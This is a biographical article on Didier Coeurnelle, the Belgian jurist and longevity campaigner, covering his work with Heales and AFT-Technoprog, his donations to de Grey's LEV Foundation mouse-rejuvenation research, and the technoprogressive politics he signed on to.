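# Didier Coeurnelle: Belgian longevity advocate, co-founder of Heales and figure in AFT-Technoprog

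## Who is Didier Coeurnelle, and how did he come to longevity advocacy?

Didier Coeurnelle (born 1962) is a Belgian jurist who campaigns for medical research against ageing. He co-founded the Healthy Life Extension Society, or Heales, a Belgian non-profit that promotes this research. He is also vice-president of the Association française transhumaniste, or AFT-Technoprog, a French association that wants new technologies to serve social progress. He wrote *Et si on arrêtait de vieillir !* ("What if we stopped ageing!", 2013) and co-wrote *Technoprog* (2016) with Marc Roux, AFT-Technoprog's president. He pursued this advocacy alongside a career in the Belgian federal social security administration.

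Most published facts about Coeurnelle come from biographies that he or allied organisations wrote. Dorthe's doctoral thesis, *Malédiction des objets absents* (2019), gives an outside view based on years of fieldwork inside AFT-Technoprog and interviews with him.

### The ideas behind the campaign

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to improve human health, lifespan and abilities. The word is usually traced to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used it in 1957. The organised movement emerged later, first in California. Definitions vary. John De Vos, a cell-therapy specialist interviewed in the University of Montpellier's *Live for a thousand years*, describes a school of thought that seeks to improve the human species, and points out that techniques for treating genetic disease could also raise intelligence or height.

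Coeurnelle's own definition of transhumanism is milder. In a 2013 online discussion, which Dorthe quotes, he said it means trying to understand technological advances and viewing them generally favourably, provided that people manage them well. Dorthe remarks that transhumanists stay very vague about that condition. Politically, Coeurnelle calls himself a technoprogressivist, meaning a transhumanist who wants new technologies regulated democratically and made available to everyone.

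Senescence is the biological decline that raises the risk of disease and death with age. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, and campaigners want to stop the decline that causes this. Senescent cells, a narrower topic, are cells that have stopped dividing but remain in the tissue. Drugs called senolytics are meant to clear them. Biogerontology is the study of the biology of ageing. Biogerontologists study why cells and organs decline, whereas geriatricians care for patients who have already declined.

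Radical life extension means lengthening healthy life far beyond today's maximum by slowing, stopping or reversing biological aging. That maximum is 122 years, the age at which Jeanne Calment died in 1997. In a January 2016 interview with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a technoprogressive think tank, Coeurnelle said that the best combination of existing drugs would probably add no more than a few months or years to a life like Calment's, and that anything radical would need "big medical changes".

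Amortality is life without senescence. An amortal person's risk of death would not rise with age, but unlike an immortal person, they could still die in an accident or by violence. If the yearly risk of death stayed at one in a thousand, people would live about a thousand years on average before dying.

Coeurnelle cares about this distinction, partly for publicity reasons. In interview extracts published in Fight Aging!'s *Didier Coeurnelle on Advocacy and the Transition Years for Rejuvenation Therapies* (2018), he counted it as progress that French-language newspapers now sometimes wrote about "amortalité". A few years earlier, he had seen only articles about billionaires who wanted immortality, "which makes people afraid". According to the French local news site Gomet', when a sceptical young man at the Health Future Show asked him whether he really believed that people could become immortal,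 he answered that this was not conceivable but insisted that nobody is fated to die of old age.

He is also more cautious about what is possible now than his cause might suggest. In a passage Dorthe quotes from his 2013 book, he admits that no existing method guarantees anyone a much longer life, and warns against sellers of miracle products and unreasonably optimistic authors. On Belgian television in 2018, a presenter pressed him to agree that technology could already make people amortal. He refused, as Dorthe says he habitually does, and repeated that this was still a long way off. He conceded only under further pressure, and almost reluctantly, that moving a mind onto silicon was conceivable one day.

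His view of the current science is close to that of some of transhumanism's critics. An article in *Transhumanisme*, from CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of the French national research centre, dismisses talk of 300-year lives as fantasy. It acknowledges that biologists have made real advances on ageing, but not yet enough to let people live that long. Coeurnelle could agree with that assessment, but the article also calls ageing inescapable, while he regards it as a problem that enough money and research could solve.

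### Law, social security and green politics

The only dated outline of his career is The Org's *Didier Coeurnelle*, an entry in a business directory. According to it, he studied law at the Université libre de Bruxelles from 1980 to 1986 and earned the *licence*, then the standard Belgian law degree. It lists early posts as a legal adviser at a tenants' union in Saint-Gilles, a municipality of Brussels, and at Entraide et Fraternité, a Catholic development charity. From June 1989, it lists him as a strategic communication adviser in the federal social security service.

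Only the directory gives the dates, but the job is better supported. Lifeboat Foundation's *Didier Coeurnelle*, an introduction to a filmed interview, calls him a lawyer in a federal social security agency, and Dorthe, who knew him personally, describes him as a jurist in a Belgian public administration in Brussels. It is uncertain whether he still works there in late 2026. The directory lists the post as current but is undated, and he was born in 1962, so he is now close to retirement age.

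Coeurnelle's career involved no laboratory work, which was typical of the activists Dorthe met. Dorthe found that few of the people who ran transhumanist associations worked in the sciences they hoped would transform humanity. Marc Roux trained as a historian and taught, and another leading member of the French association was a glassmaker. Many kept their profession and their activism separate, and Dorthe often had the impression that they pursued the movement like a hobby, with passion but only for part of the week. He adds that Coeurnelle and Roux had fairly flexible working hours, which left them time for journalists, conferences and administration.

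In a 2014 interview with Dorthe, Coeurnelle called himself an "amateur éclairé", an enlightened amateur, in scientific matters. He told the IEET that he does no research himself but supports other people's with money and campaigning, hoping to be one of the "triggers" for more. Dorthe reports that he shares a complaint of the English longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, that scientists have become so specialised that they miss the general trend in the fight against ageing. Coeurnelle thought a book for the public, his first, could help bring this specialised knowledge together. His writing on pensions and public health insurance is much closer to his own profession than his writing on biology, where he relies on other people's results.

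Coeurnelle's green activism appears to predate his campaign against ageing. *Didier Coeurnelle (Belgium)*, an undated profile on the site of the International Longevity Alliance, on whose board he has served, describes him as active in environmental movements for more than 20 years. The profile lists his 2013 book but not his 2016 one, so it probably dates from between the two, which would put the start of his activism in the mid-1990s at the latest. Other biographies are similar but vaguer. The Lifeboat Foundation describes him as a long-term member of the local ecology movement, and Live Forever Club's *Didier Coeurnelle* calls him "politically active in the Green movement". These texts share so many phrases that they probably go back to one original, so their agreement adds little evidence.

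His role in the movement is harder to establish. Dorthe describes him as an activist for Europe Écologie Les Verts in his own municipality. That is a French party, and Dorthe presumably meant Ecolo, its French-speaking Belgian counterpart. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Ecologisme et transhumanisme*, a pamphlet from about 2016 against green sympathy for transhumanism, calls him an elected Green in Molenbeek, another Brussels municipality. The pamphlet is openly hostile and gives no source for the claim. His biographies mention activity in the movement but no elected office.

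### What he says about his reasons

Coeurnelle explains his motives most directly in *Didier Coeurnelle*, a short, undated entry on the campaign site I Am Transhuman, where he answers the question of why he is a transhumanist. He wants to be part of a possible future in which women and men could live much longer, "if they wish so", in better health and perhaps one day without ageing. (The English text calls this last state "mortality", surely a slip for "amortality".) He adds that sustainable bodies would give people more time to love, help and discover one another and to secure a sustainable environment for the planet.

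His second reason is that he wants to change himself, "with technology and with other means", to become happier, more attentive to others and better able to understand the world. He calls this becoming "more human".

In this statement, Coeurnelle values longer life mainly for what people would do with the extra years. He also uses the vocabulary of a green activist, applying "sustainable" to the body and to the planet in the same sentence. He asserts that people who live longer would take better care of the environment but does not explain why, and someone who worries about population and consumption could expect the opposite.

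The text is also limited as evidence of how he came to the cause, because it describes his hopes, and people can come to such hopes in many ways.

### Early memberships and gifts

Coeurnelle is a lifelong member of Longecity, a non-profit online community where people interested in life extension exchange research news and experiences. It began in the early 2000s as the Immortality Institute and later changed its name. His biography at the Live Forever Club and the Lifespan.io profile *Didier Coeurnelle* still use the old name, which suggests that he joined before the change. The old name is an odd fit with his view that the word "immortality" frightens the public.

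He also gave money, telling the IEET in 2016 that he had for many years donated "an important part of my income" to the SENS Foundation. SENS stands for Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, Aubrey de Grey's programme. De Grey treats ageing as an accumulation of damage in cells and tissues, and proposes to repair it periodically so that it never reaches the level that causes disease. Dorthe describes de Grey as self-taught in biology and as one of the heroes of longevitism, the pursuit of healthy life without a fixed limit. De Grey has written that he expects many people alive today to reach the age of one thousand.

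Coeurnelle named no sums, and the claim about his income is his own. Dorthe says the foundation was created in 2009, so "many years" could mean seven at most by the time of the interview, unless Coeurnelle was also counting earlier gifts to the same research. He quite possibly was, because de Grey's programme was previously part of the Methuselah Foundation, an American charity that de Grey and David Gobel set up in the early 2000s and that became known for a prize for long-lived laboratory mice.

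Coeurnelle gave to that charity as well. He belongs to the Methuselah 300, a group of donors who pledged to fund it, and he told the IEET he was proud that his name is on the group's monument in the US Virgin Islands. The monument honours people who supported the foundation over roughly a decade, so his gifts may well go back to the 2000s, though he gives no year. He continued to give, and in October 2024 the LEV Foundation, which de Grey now runs, credited his support for its research on rejuvenating mice.

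Coeurnelle freely calls himself a transhumanist, and he has no laboratory whose reputation the label could harm. When a French journalist asked de Grey, who had received donations from Coeurnelle, in 2014 whether he was a transhumanist, de Grey kept deflecting the question and said that he was only a medical researcher.

### A beginning without a date

Coeurnelle does not say in any of these statements when he took up the cause or what prompted him. The 2016 interview covers his donations, his organisations and the therapies he finds promising, but not how he became involved. When he gives his reasons, he does not connect his interest in ageing to his working life in social security, although longer lives are a daily concern in that field.

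Dorthe offers some general evidence on how members of AFT-Technoprog came to transhumanism. In an internal survey that 124 people answered, most described a personal and rather solitary path, and an overwhelming majority said nobody around them had introduced them to the subject. About half mentioned science fiction, games or other works of imagination. Others cited reading on the web, an expert in the media, or a happy or painful event in their own lives. Several members said in later exchanges that they had been transhumanists for years before they came across the word. These accounts may fit Coeurnelle, but they are not evidence about him in particular.

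He has said more about why other people stay away. In 2017 he told Dorthe that he did not understand why so many of them felt unconcerned by technological progress or laughed at it. A year later, in the interview that Fight Aging! excerpted, he told volunteers of the Life Extension Advocacy Foundation that the reason was fear. He said that death by old age is awful and so far unavoidable, and that people unconsciously persuade themselves that a longer life would be no better.

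The earliest recorded date for his activism is 2008, when, according to The Org, he began his role in AFT-Technoprog. He was then about 46 and had spent nearly two decades in the civil service. He co-founded Heales in 2009.

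## What has he built with Heales and the international longevity networks?

Coeurnelle explained how he came to longevity advocacy in *An Interview With Didier Coeurnelle*, published in August 2018 on the Life Extension Advocacy Foundation's site. He said that for decades he had given a big part of his income to fight hunger and easily avoidable diseases. A little over ten years before the interview, he asked himself which diseases those were, and discovered that most deaths in modern societies come from diseases of old age and that some people were trying to stop them. "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" by the philosopher Nick Bostrom convinced him to become active. In the fable, a kingdom has fed its people to a dragon for so long that its wise men defend the practice. Coeurnelle now gives mainly to research against ageing and a smaller part to the fight against hunger.

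### Founding and leadership

Coeurnelle began by inviting Aubrey de Grey to meet friends and activists in Brussels and in France. He then met Sven Bulterijs, a Dutch-speaking Belgian activist who was only 19. Coeurnelle says that Bulterijs persuaded him to create an organisation, and that de Grey persuaded them to meet every month.

It is unclear whether Heales was founded in 2008 or 2009. Coeurnelle told the IEET that it was created in 2009 and that he and Bulterijs were its two main creators. Lifeboat Foundation's *Sven Bulterijs*, a biography from Bulterijs's student days, gives 2008. Issue 147 of the newsletter is dated June 2021, so if it always came out monthly, the first issue appeared in April 2009, which slightly favours Coeurnelle's date. Perhaps the group started meeting in 2008 and became a legal association the next year. Heales is an *asbl*, a Belgian non-profit association,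 so its founding statutes would settle the question.

Fight Aging!'s *The Healthy Life Extension Society*, an early notice of the group from outside Belgium, quotes Heales's original argument that ageing causes 90% of deaths in the richest countries, and that the only way to prevent the illnesses of old age is to attack ageing itself. Heales therefore wanted to inform the public about biogerontology, support research and talk to the European authorities. According to Live Forever Club's *Heales (Healthy Life Extension Society)*, it also wanted to offer "a reassuring ethical framework" for the debate, which fits Coeurnelle's dislike of talk about immortality.

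Heales had five co-chairs in January 2016. A board list from May 2019 has seven members, only two of them co-chairs, Bulterijs and Coeurnelle. Bulterijs, then a doctoral student in the biology of ageing at Ghent University, was also the scientific adviser. Coeurnelle was also coordinator and secretary, so he probably did much of the daily work. He was still co-chair in October 2024. There is also a German association, which Live Forever Club's *The Society for Healthy Aging and Prevention* lists separately as Heales Germany.

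The International Longevity Alliance calls Heales the largest non-profit of its kind in continental Europe. The profile *Sven Bulterijs, Ph.D* repeats the claim in almost the same words, so the claim probably comes from Heales. It may well be true, because the field is small, but showing that would take membership or budget figures.

### Meetings, newsletter, symposium and films

Members meet monthly in a Brussels café called A la mort subite ("Sudden death"), a name Coeurnelle enjoys. They discuss scientific and political news about longevity.

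Coeurnelle also started a monthly newsletter, *La mort de la mort* ("The death of death"). In January 2016 it existed only in French. He saw no need for an English version because English readers already had two good weekly newsletters, *Fight Aging!* and *The Longevity Reporter*. By August 2018 there was an English edition, and Dutch and Spanish editions followed before October 2024. The newsletter has run for more than a decade, but without circulation figures it is hard to tell how many people outside the movement read it.

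The Eurosymposium on Healthy Ageing is a more ambitious project. The Kurzweil Library's *Eurosymposium on Healthy Ageing (EHA)* (2012) announced the first symposium for 12–14 December 2012 at the Royal Library in Brussels, in cooperation with the Leyden Academy on Vitality and Ageing, a Dutch institute. Bulterijs moderated a panel on the causes of ageing that included de Grey and academic researchers such as David Gems and Diana van Heemst. Denigma, a website about ageing research, called the meeting "a smashing success".

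The symposium has taken place roughly every two years since. In *Did you already registered for the Eurosymposium on Healthy Ageing in Brussels*, his invitation to the 2016 meeting, Coeurnelle (2016) promised two days of science and a third, more "social" day on how to rid the world of senescence. He hoped participants would adopt a "Longevitist Declaration". The November 2018 meeting also had a day for social questions. Coeurnelle admitted that many scientists feel uneasy about advocacy and that some would leave before the last day, but argued that researchers need public opinion on their side and that publicity helps raise money.

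Later meetings were smaller or cheaper to attend. The 2022 meeting was a free two-day online event, according to Live Forever Club's *Eurosymposium on Healthy Ageing 2022*. The seventh edition, on 22 November 2024, returned to Brussels for a single day and focused on data and artificial intelligence. Live Forever Club's *7th Eurosymposium on Healthy Ageing (EHA)* describes it as a meeting of scientists, though several of the twelve speakers were entrepreneurs or worked in business development. Another was due in 2026 on the usual schedule, but it is unclear whether it took place.

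Heales also tried to recruit artists. Coeurnelle thought that films, including documentaries, mostly showed life extension in a negative light, and that video was probably the best way to reach people. The first film competition, in 2015, nearly failed for lack of entries until eight usable ones arrived in the last days. For the second, in 2018, Heales joined the SENS Research Foundation and the ILA and offered a first prize of $10,000. Each film had to answer one of four common objections:

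- Ageing is natural and therefore good.
- Ageing is separate from disease, so medicine should leave it alone.
- Longer life would mean longer frailty. Campaigners call this the Tithonus error, after the man in Greek myth who received eternal life without eternal youth.
- Only the rich would benefit.

The organisers of the Longevity Film Competition asked for a "(very) short movie", according to Fight Aging!'s *The Longevity Film Competition, Advocacy for Rejuvenation Research*. The winner, Adam Ford's *The End of Aging*, ran for almost 20 minutes and explains the science at length. It was perhaps not quite the quick emotional appeal that Coeurnelle had in mind when he said that one image is often worth a thousand words. Sources differ on the other prizes. *The Winners of the Longevity Film Competition*, published on the day of the announcement, puts Tim Maupin's *8 Years On*, about his father's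 survival of a stroke, second and *Undoing Aging* third. The International Longevity Alliance lists *Mintiendo al tiempo* second and Maupin's film third. Maupin had already shared first prize in 2015, which suggests that the pool of film-makers was still small.

### The ILA, the IEET and Humanity+

The ILA connects longevity activists and their organisations across countries. According to one biography, Coeurnelle was a founding member; according to another, he joined its board in July 2015. Both could be true if he helped set up the network and joined the board later. He was still on the board in October 2024.

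The ILA and Heales organised the film competition and the later symposia together, and they have some people in common. Alexander Tietz, listed as Heales's treasurer in 2019, is also a director of the ILA. In *The Brussels Summit of Longevity Activists*, Ilia Stambler, a historian of the life-extension movement and an activist himself, thanks Coeurnelle, Bulterijs and the French activist Edouard Debonneuil for organising a summit in Brussels that included a street demonstration. Stambler was delighted that the participants could act together so quickly.

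Coeurnelle's other affiliations are looser. Live Forever Club's profile lists him as a member of the IEET's advisory board, but does not show whether he still is. It also lists the 2021 TransVision conference in Madrid, which the international transhumanist group Humanity+ organised. That listing is not evidence that he held a post in Humanity+.

### Money for rats and mice

Heales has paid for some research itself. According to Rise of The Ageless Starman's *Brainstorming on AI & Data privacy* (2021), a podcast episode with Coeurnelle, it gave $25,000 on two occasions to Rodolfo Goya and Harold Katcher for studies of plasma, the liquid part of blood, in rats. Katcher had reported signs of rejuvenation in old rats but not whether they lived longer, which disappointed many followers. Heales wanted to find out whether they did. In March 2024, Live Forever Club summarised an Argentine experiment,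 probably Goya's, in which old rats that received young blood lived longer and looked healthier.

Coeurnelle's personal gift to de Grey's new foundation was much larger. De Grey had set up the Longevity Escape Velocity (LEV) Foundation in 2022 after his break with SENS, and New Atlas reported that it was entirely under his control.

Coeurnelle donated €200,000 to LEV Foundation and offered up to another €200,000 if other donors matched it by the end of October 2024, according to the foundation's notice, *Donations from Didier Coeurnelle enable next phase of Robust Mouse Rejuvenation research* (2024). De Grey called it by far the largest donation Coeurnelle had made. The notice also describes him as a senior civil servant in Brussels, so he had not yet retired at 62.

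The foundation wants to give middle-aged mice several treatments at once, each repairing a different kind of damage. Coeurnelle had liked this approach for years. In 2016 he praised Debonneuil and the American writer Josh Mitteldorf for proposing to search for "magic combinations" of promising products in mice.

LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* aims to add at least 12 months to both the average and the maximum lifespan of mice, with treatment starting only at 18 months of age. The mice must come from a strain that lives at least 30 months on average. Since such mice have about a year left when treatment starts, reaching the target would roughly double their remaining life.

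The first study began in February 2023 with 1,000 mice aged about 19 months, comparable to people of 60. The researchers divided them into ten groups of each sex and tested four treatments, alone and in some combinations:

- rapamycin, a drug that slows ageing in mice by acting on their metabolism;
- a senolytic;
- gene therapy with telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens the protective ends of chromosomes;
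- blood stem cells from young donors.

The researchers gave some control mice sham treatment and left others unhandled, to separate the effects of the therapies from the stress of receiving them.

The last mouse died on 12 February 2025, and the foundation called the result a "qualified win". Mice that received all four treatments lived longer on average than the controls, but the oldest survivors did not live radically longer, so the study missed its target. In males, the full combination did better than rapamycin alone for most of the study, but in females rapamycin alone did nearly as well as the combination.

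The females that received everything except rapamycin are the most puzzling group. They survived as well as the best groups for a year, then died off quickly until their survival matched that of the controls. The foundation concludes that the repair worked but that one dose was not enough, because the damage returned. That is plausible, but some of the treatments may also have done harm. De Grey noted in June 2024, in *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, his running log of the study, that this was the first female group to die out entirely, and the foundation says that the stem-cell procedure was physically stressful. Chance could also explain why this group died out first, since that depends on the last few survivors in each group.

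The senolytic produced no statistically significant benefit on its own, probably because it broke down in the gut. The foundation has stored tissue that could help explain the results, but lacked the money to analyse it. Fight Aging!'s *Treatment of Aging Will Require Combined Therapies, But Haphazard Combination Doesn't Work* concludes that the foundation "seems to be proving their point" about combining therapies. Its author is sympathetic to the damage-repair theory, and the evidence so far is better in males than in females.

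Coeurnelle's gift came too late to affect this study, but it paid for pilot work on the second. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* plan describes a study of 2,000 mice and eight treatments, some given in repeated doses. All the mice except the true controls would get rapamycin, so the other treatments would have to improve on its effect. The foundation estimates that the study will cost $5 million, more than twenty times Coeurnelle's €200,000. It first hoped to start in the second half of 2025. In the foundation's *Progress at LEVF* (2025), its director David Wood moved the likely start of the main phase to around mid-2026 and expected significant results in 2028.

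### Influence on European policy

Heales is based in Brussels, where the European Union makes much of its policy, and Coeurnelle has said that convincing people there is one of its goals. In 2016 he told the IEET that in an ideal world European health institutions would invest huge sums in biogerontology, but that they did not. In 2018 he described the movement's collective advocacy as "Not enough yet and not fast enough."

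He did see some progress in the previous year or two, when some European civil servants working on "healthy ageing" seemed very interested in health data and research. But he did not say Heales had caused this interest, and governments have many other reasons to want better health data.

The same interview includes a more definite success, a new code for "ageing-related" conditions in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The interviewer credited lobbying by groups such as the Biogerontology Research Foundation. Coeurnelle had earlier named Daria Khaltourina, later a speaker at his symposium, as one of the people who wanted ageing included. Heales was close to people in the campaign, but that does not show it contributed to the result.

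The LEV Foundation helped five European companies and organisations apply for a grant from the EU's Pathfinder programme for parts of the mouse research, but the application narrowly failed. It needed at least 4 points out of 5 on each of three criteria. It got 4.25 for impact and 4.5 for implementation, but only 3.75 for excellence, partly because an evaluator found the project insufficiently novel.

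Coeurnelle is also one of more than 80 co-authors, including Stambler and Tietz-Latza, of *The need to increase support for healthy ageing and longevity research*, a 2026 appeal in the journal *Mechanisms of Ageing and Development*. They ask the EU to create a programme to coordinate and support research in this field. They argue that the EU funds research on cancer, heart disease and dementia separately and neglects the ageing processes that contribute to all of them. Many of the co-authors work at universities and research institutes, so Coeurnelle's cause now has many allies outside the activist groups. But they write that the EU still has no such programme, 17 years after Coeurnelle and Bulterijs set out to persuade it.

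## What is his part in AFT-Technoprog and its politics?

Coeurnelle's politics are easier to see in AFT-Technoprog than in Heales, which campaigns only on ageing. AFT-Technoprog also takes positions on surrogacy, drugs, basic income and the risks of nanotechnology.

Coeurnelle was not one of AFT-Technoprog's founders. The association grew out of a Yahoo mailing list that Stéphane Gounari, Alberto Masala and others started in November 2007. According to Dorthe, Gounari, Masala, Marc Roux and Florent Bergin were its first leaders when it became a legal association, and by 2018 only Roux, its president throughout, was still active. Insee's *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2025), an extract from the French register of organisations, gives the association's starting date as 8 February 2010. The 2008 date that the business directory gives for Coeurnelle's role is therefore too early for a post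 in the legal association, though he may have joined the mailing list that year.

The association was tiny at first. Dorthe joined in 2010 as member number 10, and there were about twenty members in 2013 and just over a hundred in 2017. Because members lived as far apart as Brussels and a Greek island, the leaders met online once a month, starting at 8:30 p.m. and often finishing after midnight. Members' fees, normally €30 a year, paid for most of the work. The leaders discussed private sponsorship several times but put it off because they feared it would harm the association's image and independence.

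The association has had a political programme on its website since 2011. It wants the law to allow surrogacy and the personal use of drugs that might improve thinking. It also wants a basic income, net neutrality, public support for longevity research and fewer restrictions on research with embryonic stem cells.

AFT-Technoprog's most precise demand is for more research into the risks of nanotechnology, an unusual request from people whom opponents accuse of blind faith in technology. The association estimated that studies of risk received 2–3% of nanotechnology research budgets in the United States and 6–7% in France, and it proposed 15% as a first step.

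Members do not seem to treat the programme as binding. In June 2017 they argued at length on their mailing list about whether the association should take a position on surrogacy, and Dorthe notes that nobody mentioned that it already had one.

### A left-wing transhumanism

The first organised transhumanists, the Californian Extropians, were strongly libertarian and wanted to free individuals from regulation. James Hughes, an American sociologist who directs the IEET, set out the main alternative in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He argued that the usual political map, with one axis for economics and another for social values, needed a third for attitudes to altering human beings. Transhumanists are at one end of this axis, and at the other are people who oppose using technology to alter human nature, whom transhumanists call bioconservatives. Two people can agree about changing the body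 and still disagree about taxes or public health care.

Libertarians and technoprogressives both want people to be free to change their own bodies, but technoprogressives also want the state to fund the research, control the risks and give everyone access to the results. Roux (2023) describes technoprogressivism as left-wing transhumanism. He says that in the 2000s more than 40% of the roughly 2,000 members of the movement's international organisation identified as technoprogressive and about 20% as libertarian. These figures are best read as rough proportions, because they come from internal surveys and Roux leads a technoprogressive association.

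Roux also belongs to Attac, a group critical of economic globalisation, and likes to adapt its movement's slogan to "another transhumanism is possible". Dorthe found that many members of his association were not on the left, but that those most in favour of free markets usually stayed silent on the mailing lists.

The association's politics led it to break with Laurent Alexandre, a French entrepreneur who had done far more than its members to make transhumanism famous in France. His 2011 book had the same title as Coeurnelle's newsletter, *La mort de la mort*, and he spoke at the association's second public conference that June. Its leaders admired him at first and tolerated his provocations for years because he brought publicity. In 2017 he told a Swiss newspaper that people without enhancements would disappear and that this would be no loss. The following year he wrote a column urging gifted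 women to have more children. In March 2018 the association publicly rejected what it called his elitist and aggressive discourse.

AFT-Technoprog's milder version of transhumanism has partly won over at least one critic. In a French radio debate in May 2015, the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier told Coeurnelle that he found him and his colleagues likeable and respectable, and closer to "hyperhumanism" than to transhumanism. The association's leaders seem to have considered this a small victory. Dorthe is less sure that it helped them, because Besnier went on to treat the harsher American version as the real danger, and a harmless transhumanism gets less attention.

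### Coeurnelle's posts

Coeurnelle spoke at the association's first public conference, in Paris on 17 January 2011, where the programme listed him as co-president of Heales. According to his Live Forever Club profile, he also took part in the second. IEET's *Affiliates* and his Lifespan.io profile both list him as a board member, but neither has a date, so it is unclear when he joined the leadership.

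He was vice-president by October 2016, when Pièces et main d'œuvre gave him that title in its pamphlet on ecology and transhumanism. It also called him and Roux the two spokesmen of French-speaking transhumanism, which may only describe what they did, since they were the people journalists usually met. He signed as vice-president in November 2017, and Dorthe still gave him the title in his January 2019 thesis.

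It is uncertain whether Coeurnelle is still vice-president of AFT-Technoprog in late 2026. The biography he supplied to I Am Transhuman lists him as vice-president and as a board member of the international group Humanity+, but it is undated. The association has continued. Insee listed it as active in April 2025, and OpenAgenda's *Café-Débat* announces a later discussion led by a secondary-school pupil who had published a manifesto for equality between humans and AI in June 2025.

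Dorthe writes that AFT-Technoprog owes its energy very largely to Roux and Coeurnelle. Roux, Coeurnelle and a computer scientist who uses the name Alexandre Technoprog sent the most messages on both the public list and the members' list.

Coeurnelle's contacts in longevity research were of limited use to the association. The biologist Miroslav Radman provided a quotation to promote Coeurnelle's 2013 book, but at least twice agreed to speak at the association's conferences and then did not come. Dorthe found this typical of scientists, who might take an interest in transhumanist questions but usually kept it discreet.

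Dorthe was partly an insider. He paid his membership fee every year, attended the leaders' online meetings and had sent 606 messages to their private lists by March 2018. He refused several invitations to stand for election because he did not want to become an activist. His involvement meant he knew who did the work, but he also liked the people he was studying. Anders Sandberg, a veteran of the movement, burst out laughing when Dorthe told a transhumanist conference that some academics thought his subjects were manipulating him.

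### The Technoprogressive Declaration

Roux organised TransVision 2014 in Paris. *Marc Roux*, a biography on the site of the French music research institute IRCAM, calls it the first international transhumanist seminar in France. The association had long tried to interest politicians, and its leaders were delighted when one Socialist member of parliament came. Hughes had circulated a draft declaration beforehand, and a smaller group worked on it at the conference.

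Hughes (2014), in *Technoprogressive Declaration*, posted the result on 22 November and listed the participants as himself for the IEET, David Wood of the London Futurists, Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism, and "the members" of AFT-Technoprog, whom he did not name. Coeurnelle was a listed speaker at the conference and may well have been present, but that does not show that he helped draft the declaration.

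The text begins by calling the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and says that new technologies could make it much better or much worse. Its main demands are:

- far more public research into anti-ageing therapies, and access to them for everyone;
- a guaranteed income, health care and lifelong education, as machines destroy jobs and people live longer;
- faster approval of drugs and medical devices;
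- more rights for "all persons, human or not";
- international work to reduce risks to humanity's survival.

The signatories also wanted alliances with trade unions and with movements for reproductive rights, disabled people, sexual minorities and drug-law reform. According to Dorthe, eight organisations and more than fifty people from about fifteen countries signed.

The first demand is Coeurnelle's cause, worded almost as he would put it. This is consistent with him having helped write it, but Hughes had supported the same idea for years.

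Dorthe finds the declaration perhaps still too vague, and the line about non-human persons strange and imprecise. He explains that an earlier version of the line mentioned rights for animals such as great apes and dolphins, but the French leaders, fearing ridicule in France, asked Hughes to remove the examples. The general principle that remained is arguably easier to mock.

The declaration's signatories saw "no distinction" between therapy and enhancement and wanted health care for all, which also raises a practical problem. Public insurers use some such distinction to decide what to pay for. Without it, they would have to cover every improvement or find another limit, and the declaration does not include one. Coeurnelle, who worked in social security, would have known this problem well.

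Hughes had hoped the declaration would unite technoprogressives across borders. To his surprise, some of them began founding national political parties instead. Twyman and Wood helped set up a British one in early 2015. One of its founders, Alexander Karran, stood for parliament that year as an independent and won 59 of about 42,000 votes. AFT-Technoprog also considered entering politics but held back. Some members thought an election campaign would use up its few volunteers on a symbolic gesture, and others feared that a clearer political alignment would put off recruits.

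### Brussels, November 2017

TransVision was held in Coeurnelle's home city on 9–11 November 2017. Roux, as president, and Coeurnelle, as vice-president, signed the closing press release, which is available on Wood's blog, dw2blog. It is the clearest political statement Coeurnelle signed in these years. They announced that transhumanists from 20 countries had united around the declaration, and repeated its opening lines. They called for a "sustainable abundance" of clean energy, healthy food and affordable health care "with no-one left behind". They also urged the World Health Organization to include longevity in its programme for 2019–2023.

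The participants gave a transhumanist costume to Manneken-Pis, the small bronze statue of a urinating boy that people in Brussels like to dress up. The release calls the statue the city's "oldest and rejuvenated citizen", and its French version says the gift expressed a wish for much longer healthy lives for all.

At Wood's initiative, a workshop added ten clarifications to the declaration. Several are about democracy. The participants wanted a free press, independent judges, peaceful changes of government and a system in which the best ideas win, "rather than the loudest and richest voices". They also added a "super society" of solidarity and resilience to the usual transhumanist hopes for longer life, greater intelligence and more happiness.

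Other changes softened the 2014 text. The participants now rejected any "hard distinction" between therapy and enhancement, which still allows for a blurred one. They still wanted to free people from toil, but acknowledged that hard work can be good for people. They also asked for regulations that adapt quickly, but didn't say who should write them.

The last clarification returns to the subject of animals, offering the rights of persons to animals and artificial life forms that technology has made more conscious. Three years earlier, the French leaders had thought dolphins too much for the French public, and this proposal is much stranger. It is unclear whether Coeurnelle helped word it, since the ten points came from the workshop and the press release quotes only the first.

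### The quarrel with Pièces et main d'œuvre

The fiercest attack on Coeurnelle's politics came from Pièces et main d'œuvre, an anti-industrial group from Grenoble that shares his concern for the environment. Its activists had become known for disrupting a public debate on synthetic biology in Paris in 2013, some of them dressed as apes. AFT-Technoprog was so worried about them that it checked every booking for TransVision 2014 and kept watch at the door. Three people handed out leaflets outside, while another attended unnoticed and wrote a scathing report.

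In 2016 Primevère, a large ecological fair in Lyon, invited Coeurnelle to speak. Its programme promised a much longer life that would respect the environment "not despite, but thanks to" science. Opponents protested, and the fair withdrew the invitation. The association complained publicly of pressure, and Dorthe also thinks the group helped cause the cancellation.

That October, the group Pièces et main d'œuvre published an essay against green transhumanism, signed by TomJo. In it, the group also claims that Coeurnelle is an elected Green in Molenbeek, but this is unconfirmed.

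TomJo mainly argues that ecologists should remove the causes of environmental damage, whereas transhumanists want to adapt people to it. He quotes an article in which Roux calls human beings far more "malleable" than the planet and suggests adapting our bodies to new conditions. TomJo sees this as surrender presented as progress and argues that the weak would suffer most.

TomJo also objects on political grounds to some transhumanists' hope of making people kinder with drugs or genetic selection. He argues that society goes wrong because owners, politicians and technicians pursue their interests, not because they lack empathy, and that people need to overthrow them rather than improve their morals. He also quotes the French essayist Luc Ferry, who wrote of human beings directing their own evolution, and asks whether Ferry means the people or the technocrats in charge.

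The point about adaptation is serious, and Roux's own words support it. It is weaker against Coeurnelle, whom TomJo quotes only from the fair's programme and as co-author of *Technoprog*. Much of the essay is about other people, such as the philosopher Matthew Liao, who suggested that shorter humans would need less food and energy.

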